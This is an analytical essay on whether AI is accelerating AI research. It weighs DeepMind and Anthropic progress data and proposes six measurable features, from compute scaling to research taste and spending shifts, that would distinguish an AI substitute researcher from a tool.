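Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model did score above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

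About 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Giving an agent a few instructions may be much quicker than writing the code, so AI could still have saved a lot of time on those changes. But each change had to wait for someone's attention, which might have become the bottleneck.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and it may not contradict that trend. Faster releases are compatible with a steady index if each new model is a smaller step, and AI may also have become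 more useful between the two statements.

The difference between DeepMind and Anthropic may partly reflect how each company measures progress. Their indexes may not use the same tests, and METR's lowest estimates for Anthropic, 1.1 to 1.4, are close to no acceleration. Anthropic's agents may also do more of the research than DeepMind's, or Anthropic may have had more room to improve after its slow period. DeepMind's experience still shows that a laboratory can let AI write most of its code without its models improving visibly faster.

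An industry-wide trend could not easily settle this, because a total can accelerate even if none of its parts does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The best available model's score could likewise start rising faster if a company whose models had always improved faster took the lead.

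### What one year of data can show

When progress speeds up over one year, it is hard to tell whether this is the start of a growth effect or the first part of a level effect, which fades. Suppose again that staff and experiment compute double every year, which keeps software progress steady, and that AI suddenly provides a labour uplift of 4. The pace of software progress doubles at first. If the uplift then stays at 4, progress slows again as improvements get harder to find. To keep the doubled pace, the uplift has to reach 16 after one year and 64 after two. The table assumes that software supplied half of earlier progress.

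| Average rate (old rate = 1) | Software, year 1 | Software, year 2 | Overall, year 1 | Overall, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift stays at 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Uplift rises to 16, then 64 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first year, overall progress differs between the two cases by only 0.2, much less than the 1.3 width of METR's confidence interval. The gap doubles in the second year, and the direction of the trend becomes more informative than its average.

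Unreleased models already provide some evidence of a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR found that they made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. But this evidence comes from a few models, all tested on benchmarks with few difficult questions left.

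The jump at Mythos Preview may also have come from unusually high training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have used more than the trend would predict, because leaked information described it as part of a new and larger class. If so, progress could slow again once compute returns to its trend. METR concluded that training compute did not grow faster, which counts against this explanation for the year as a whole, but a single model could still have been unusually large.

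Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, since better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. She writes that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement in the models adds to labour uplift. In the example, progress stays at twice its old pace if the uplift doubles with each year's worth of software progress, measured at the old pace. It accelerates without limit only if the uplift more than quadruples over the same amount of progress. METR's randomised trial allows a rough comparison. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6 and made participants 1.8 times as fast as they were with the older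 model. If software was improving at twice its old pace, those four months contained eight months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the uplift was rising 2.4-fold per year's worth. That would be enough to sustain the faster pace but not to make it accelerate without limit. A single eight-hour task is far too little to establish such a rate, but METR could measure it much better by repeating the trial with each new model and including tasks that have no simple score.

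## Features that distinguish a substitute researcher from a tool

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) records two views of what was already happening in the laboratories. Some people saw the start of a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. Others saw a more mundane change, like moving from machine code to a modern programming language.

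The belief that full automation is near has since gained open support inside the companies. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the letter implies the companies are close to fully automating AI research.

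### Four models of automated research

Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's participants easily talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. The workshop report describes four models.

In the "explosion" version of the productivity-multiplier model, AI at first does a small share of the work and makes research perhaps 20% more productive. As AI improves, it does a larger share, and the multiplier grows to 10, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them. In the "fizzle" version, AI also takes over more of the work, but the extra research isn't enough to keep the improvements compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early. In terms of the idea production function, the explosion happens when each improvement in AI adds enough effective researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty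 of the next improvement.

In the Amdahl's law model, AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot, for example, devise a new research programme or operate a data centre. Those activities determine how fast research goes, and people stay closely involved. In the expanding pie model, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it. Fast progress alone doesn't show that AI has become a substitute, because it is consistent with both the explosion and the expanding pie.

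Toner and colleagues warn that people who expect fast progress in AI and people who expect slow progress both hold assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence. If sceptics point out that AI struggles with a mouse and keyboard, those who expect fast progress can reply that the software around the model is at fault and that better software will soon fix the problem. When AI takes over more tasks, which those who expect fast progress see as a step towards full automation, sceptics can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

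This would be harder to do if both camps agreed in advance on what to look for. Six features would help distinguish a substitute researcher from a tool, and laboratories could already measure most of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which use records that companies keep anyway.

### 1. More output from computing power alone

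A compiler does nothing until someone writes a program, so buying more computers does not by itself produce more programs. But a laboratory could copy a substitute researcher and get more research from the same number of human hours. One could measure this by giving groups of AI agents of different sizes the same research problem for a fixed period and comparing their progress.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran up to 100 agents for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips or writing a formal mathematical proof. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the agents worked independently, 50 of them achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved.

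Simple statistics explain why the returns fall so quickly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds less than the one before.

Ten teams of ten agents, with each team sharing an online forum, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. But a single team of 100 scored below a team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams similarly found an improvement to a training program that a single agent had never proposed in 100 attempts.

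In the idea production function, doubling the number of researchers multiplies growth by the same factor, however many there already are. The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI disputes this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

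Trammell therefore adds a second input to research, the technology for dividing work and combining the results. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can share code and records without years of training. That could greatly raise the limit that coordination places on progress, but would not remove it. Copies of one model also tend to approach problems in similar ways, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

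One researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast might be worth more than a hundred copies, but only if the fast researcher keeps learning from each result before choosing the next step. Trammell does not make this comparison himself. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, two agents working together for 6 hours beat one agent working for 12, whose average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 in its last 6 hours. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) likewise found that beyond a certain point, starting a new session improves results more than extending the old one. Today's agents often get stuck, so a second attempt can help them more than extra time.

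Copying researchers or speeding up their thinking would not shorten an experiment that takes a week to run. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a laboratory that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The main conclusion from the interviews was that compute for experiments would probably limit progress despite 900 times as much thinking.

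This test can mislead because computing power also makes ordinary tools more productive. A weather model forecasts better on a bigger computer, but it is still a tool. The computing power that runs the AI researcher therefore has to be measured separately from the computing power used for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) kept experiment compute fixed and made a model think longer between experiments. The model then used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at a 53% higher total cost, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

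### 2. Long, loosely specified tasks

A tool carries out a step that someone has defined, whereas a researcher often receives only a vague aim and has to work out the steps. Toner and colleagues think a high degree of automation would probably require AI to reliably complete tasks that take people several months or more. Some of these tasks would be "messy", with an imprecise goal, a lot of background to absorb and no simple measure of success. The natural measurements are the success rate at each task length and how often people have to step in. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026, which is far from reliably completing tasks that take people months.

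Agents can do much more under favourable conditions. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a one-sentence goal, to raise a small language model's test scores as far as they could. The model had not been trained for conversation. The agents had 104 hours, eight AI chips each, public data and no research advice. They chose the training data, changed the training methods and merged each other's models. The average score on six tests the agents did not know existed rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for the developer's own instruction-following version of the model. The project cost about $11,800.

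The two models were equal on average, but the agents' model was better at tasks with many steps and worse at logic and mathematics. The developer's reasoning version scored 63.0. The agents' goal was brief but not vague, because they also had a program that scored each attempt on a similar set of tests. Within an hour, all four agents had built on the same public dataset, and they tried few alternatives afterwards. After spending about $2,400, they reached a score of about 60 on the tests they could see, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more.

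Elapsed time also overstates how much work a task involves. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for training runs and evaluations, and their reasoning took 15 hours in total. A four-day project can therefore involve much less continuous thought than four days of a person's work.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much a clear measure of success matters by hiding the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks. Its efficiency relative to human experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known how their work would be scored. Still, the result suggests that a model's performance on tasks with a clear score overstates what it can do with a vague aim.

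### 3. Choosing worthwhile questions

A tool does not choose which problems to work on, a choice that, when made by a few people, shaped whole fields of Soviet and American mathematics. Choosing problems is part of research taste, as are designing experiments and interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure the last two.

TasteVal contains eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only describes experiments and draws conclusions. A second model, the same one in every attempt, writes the code and runs the experiments, so differences in coding skill don't affect the result. Each attempt can use an AI chip for up to 40 hours.

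Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

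The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The models also had weaknesses that don't show in the average. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' chosen submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. But it found none among the experts' submissions either, so these tasks may give little scope for invention.

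TasteVal supplies the problem, so the 2.3-fold advantage is evidence that AI can choose good experiments, but not that it can choose good questions. Anthropic's separate TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing the choice of questions. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort agreed with these preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 77% that Anthropic estimates for human researchers.

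Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of taste, since a highly original proposal may be unpopular at first. A better test would fund some projects that AI chose and some that people chose, hide from reviewers which were which, and compare the results later. Short of that, Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing power a company gives to AI-designed and human-designed experiments. Chan and colleagues would ask staff how AI contributed to major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Both measures show how much a company relies on AI's judgement, which may differ from how good that judgement is. Researchers might also play down AI's role to protect their own reputations.

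### 4. No new tasks that only people can do

FORTRAN led people to write larger programs, and cheap DNA sequencing gave them far more data to interpret. As long as AI creates new work for people in this way, the expanding pie model may be right. If AI were a full substitute for researchers, it could do each new task almost as soon as the task appeared.

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how the division of work was already changing in computer systems research. They used AI to design algorithms, since a program can easily test whether a new algorithm is faster. One AI-designed method for spreading work across chips ran five times as fast as the best known method. They expect people to concentrate on formulating problems and setting direction. In their survey of 31 PhD students, designing and evaluating algorithms took about 42% of research time. If AI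 did that part instantly, the research would go only 1.7 times as fast until AI took over other parts too.

Agents can create work for people, as they do in Zhou and colleagues' project. After each run, the team reads the agents' records to find slow steps and confusing commands, then improves the software the agents use. Nobody had this job before agents ran experiments, though agents may eventually do it themselves.

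Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their time among activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a classification of AI research tasks for tracking which ones are not yet automated. If laboratories repeated such measurements every few months, they could see how long people do each new task before AI takes it over. If that time fell steadily, it would be better evidence of substitution than a fall in hours spent coding.

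People may also keep a task because the rules require it. A company might insist that a person approve every large training run even if AI would decide just as well. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies publish lists of what AI may do without approval, which would help separate what AI can't do from what it isn't allowed to do. Surveys can also be misleading, because researchers may stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job.

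### 5. Spending and hiring shift from staff to AI

A laboratory's budget shows how much its managers are willing to pay for AI. In Jones's model, labour's share of research spending falls when machines take over human tasks, but not when machines get better at tasks they already do.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

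The capital share of a laboratory's spending can rise even if AI replaces nobody. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on computing, a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86%. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately how much computing power their own research agents use. They would compare this with the amount used to serve customers, to account for company growth.

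*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that there is almost no public data on what laboratories spend running AI for their own research. A partial exception is OpenAI, whose median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days.

Agents can also do most of the research while accounting for little of the spending. In Zhou and colleagues' project, the agents' thinking made up only 9% of the cost, and nearly all the rest paid for chips to train and test models. From the budget alone, the project would look like an ordinary, expensive set of experiments.

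Hiring may instead understate how much AI has replaced researchers. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers could stay high, or even rise, until AI can do the last few human tasks, because people who do those tasks become more valuable. Toner and colleagues add that a company might sideline its staff before its hiring changes. They suggest watching for a company that lays off junior engineers while hiring more research scientists, which would indicate that it expects AI to take over engineering but not research direction.

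### 6. Faster growth that sustains itself

The one-time gain from a tool fades. The gain from AI could last if each system improves the next, but this depends on how strong the feedback is. Tools can improve their successors too. Engineers have long designed new chips with software that runs on the previous generation, yet growth in transistors per chip did not accelerate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two parts of that feedback, the share of research tasks that AI can do (α) and the amount of AI labour that a given quantity of computing power provides. If Jones's bottleneck parameter is −1 and AI labour is unlimited, research effort can reach at most

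1 / (1 − α)²

times its level without AI. That is 4 times if AI can do half of the tasks and 100 times if it can do nine tenths. An AI that can do nine tenths of the tasks but is very expensive to run would still add little, because the laboratory could afford few copies. Both capability and efficiency have to be high.

Existing estimates of the feedback are weak. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that they use improvements in training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run trained models. Counting researchers may also miss gains in ability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

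Trammell's limit on parallel work also matters here, because the effect of automation depends on how fast coordination technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the usual conditions for an explosion apply. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology under study, progress accelerates less quickly. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing further acceleration.

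Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed score. If that reduction sped up over several generations of models, it would support a growth effect, as long as larger training runs did not cause it. The acceleration at Anthropic is still too recent to pass this test. A laboratory could check the cause by giving similar teams either the newest model or an older one and comparing how much each team improves the next system.

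A system can also improve part of itself without starting a lasting cycle. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the company Weco claimed evidence of "consistent recursive self-improvement" after its agent spent eight days rebuilding its own research harness, the software that organises a model's work. The gains from a better harness may run out if the model inside it stays the same. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubted that recursive self-improvement could arrive "simply by hill climbing at scale", but he remained open to rapid changes in AI's judgement and creativity.

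Forecasts depend heavily on whether current trends continue. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research taste alone would eventually make AI progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because their tasks are much smaller and easier to score than research on the largest models.

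### Six technologies compared

The table applies these tests to the earlier cases. For sequencing, the test considers more machines instead of more computing power. "Partly" means a technology shows the feature only for some of the work or only under favourable conditions. AI mathematics does best on the first test. Coding agents have a more even record, but most of their successes come from tasks with automatic scoring.

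The number of favourable ratings is a poor measure of how close a technology is to replacing researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that a single activity that only people can do, such as setting research direction, could hold back progress even after AI does everything else. Automating that last activity would barely change most metrics, but it could speed up research dramatically.

| Technology | 1. More output from computing alone | 2. Long, vague tasks | 3. Choosing questions | 4. No new human tasks | 5. Spending shifts from staff | 6. Self-sustaining growth |
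|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | No: people write every program | No: they need exact instructions | No: users choose what to calculate | No: people took on larger programs | No: more staff learned to program | No: the main cost saving came once |
| Chip design software | Partly: longer searches can improve a layout | No: it needs a detailed description | No: engineers decide what the chip does | No: checking designs became a larger job | No: checkers came to outnumber designers | Partly: gains lasted 17 years, but people built the new tools |
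| DNA sequencing | No: more data still need interpretation | No: it reads a prepared sample | No: researchers choose the samples | No: it created new fields of study | Unclear: cost records omit most analysis | No: gene discovery sped up, then slowed |
| AlphaFold | Partly: it makes more predictions of one kind | No: it answers one precise question | No: biologists choose the proteins | No: predictions led to new experiments | No sign: experimental work continued as before | No: predicting proteins does not build a better AlphaFold |
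| AI mathematics | Yes: one prompt was often enough for a result | Partly: proofs are long, but problems are exact | Not shown: people supplied the problems | No: people must explain and absorb the proofs | Unclear: no figures on mathematicians' jobs | Unclear: only months of results |
| Coding agents, late 2026 | Partly: more agents help, with falling returns | Partly: they succeed mainly where scoring is clear | Partly: they choose experiments well, but people set most goals | No: people direct agents and review their work | Partly: agent use is rising, but budgets are secret | Unclear: about a year of faster progress at one company |
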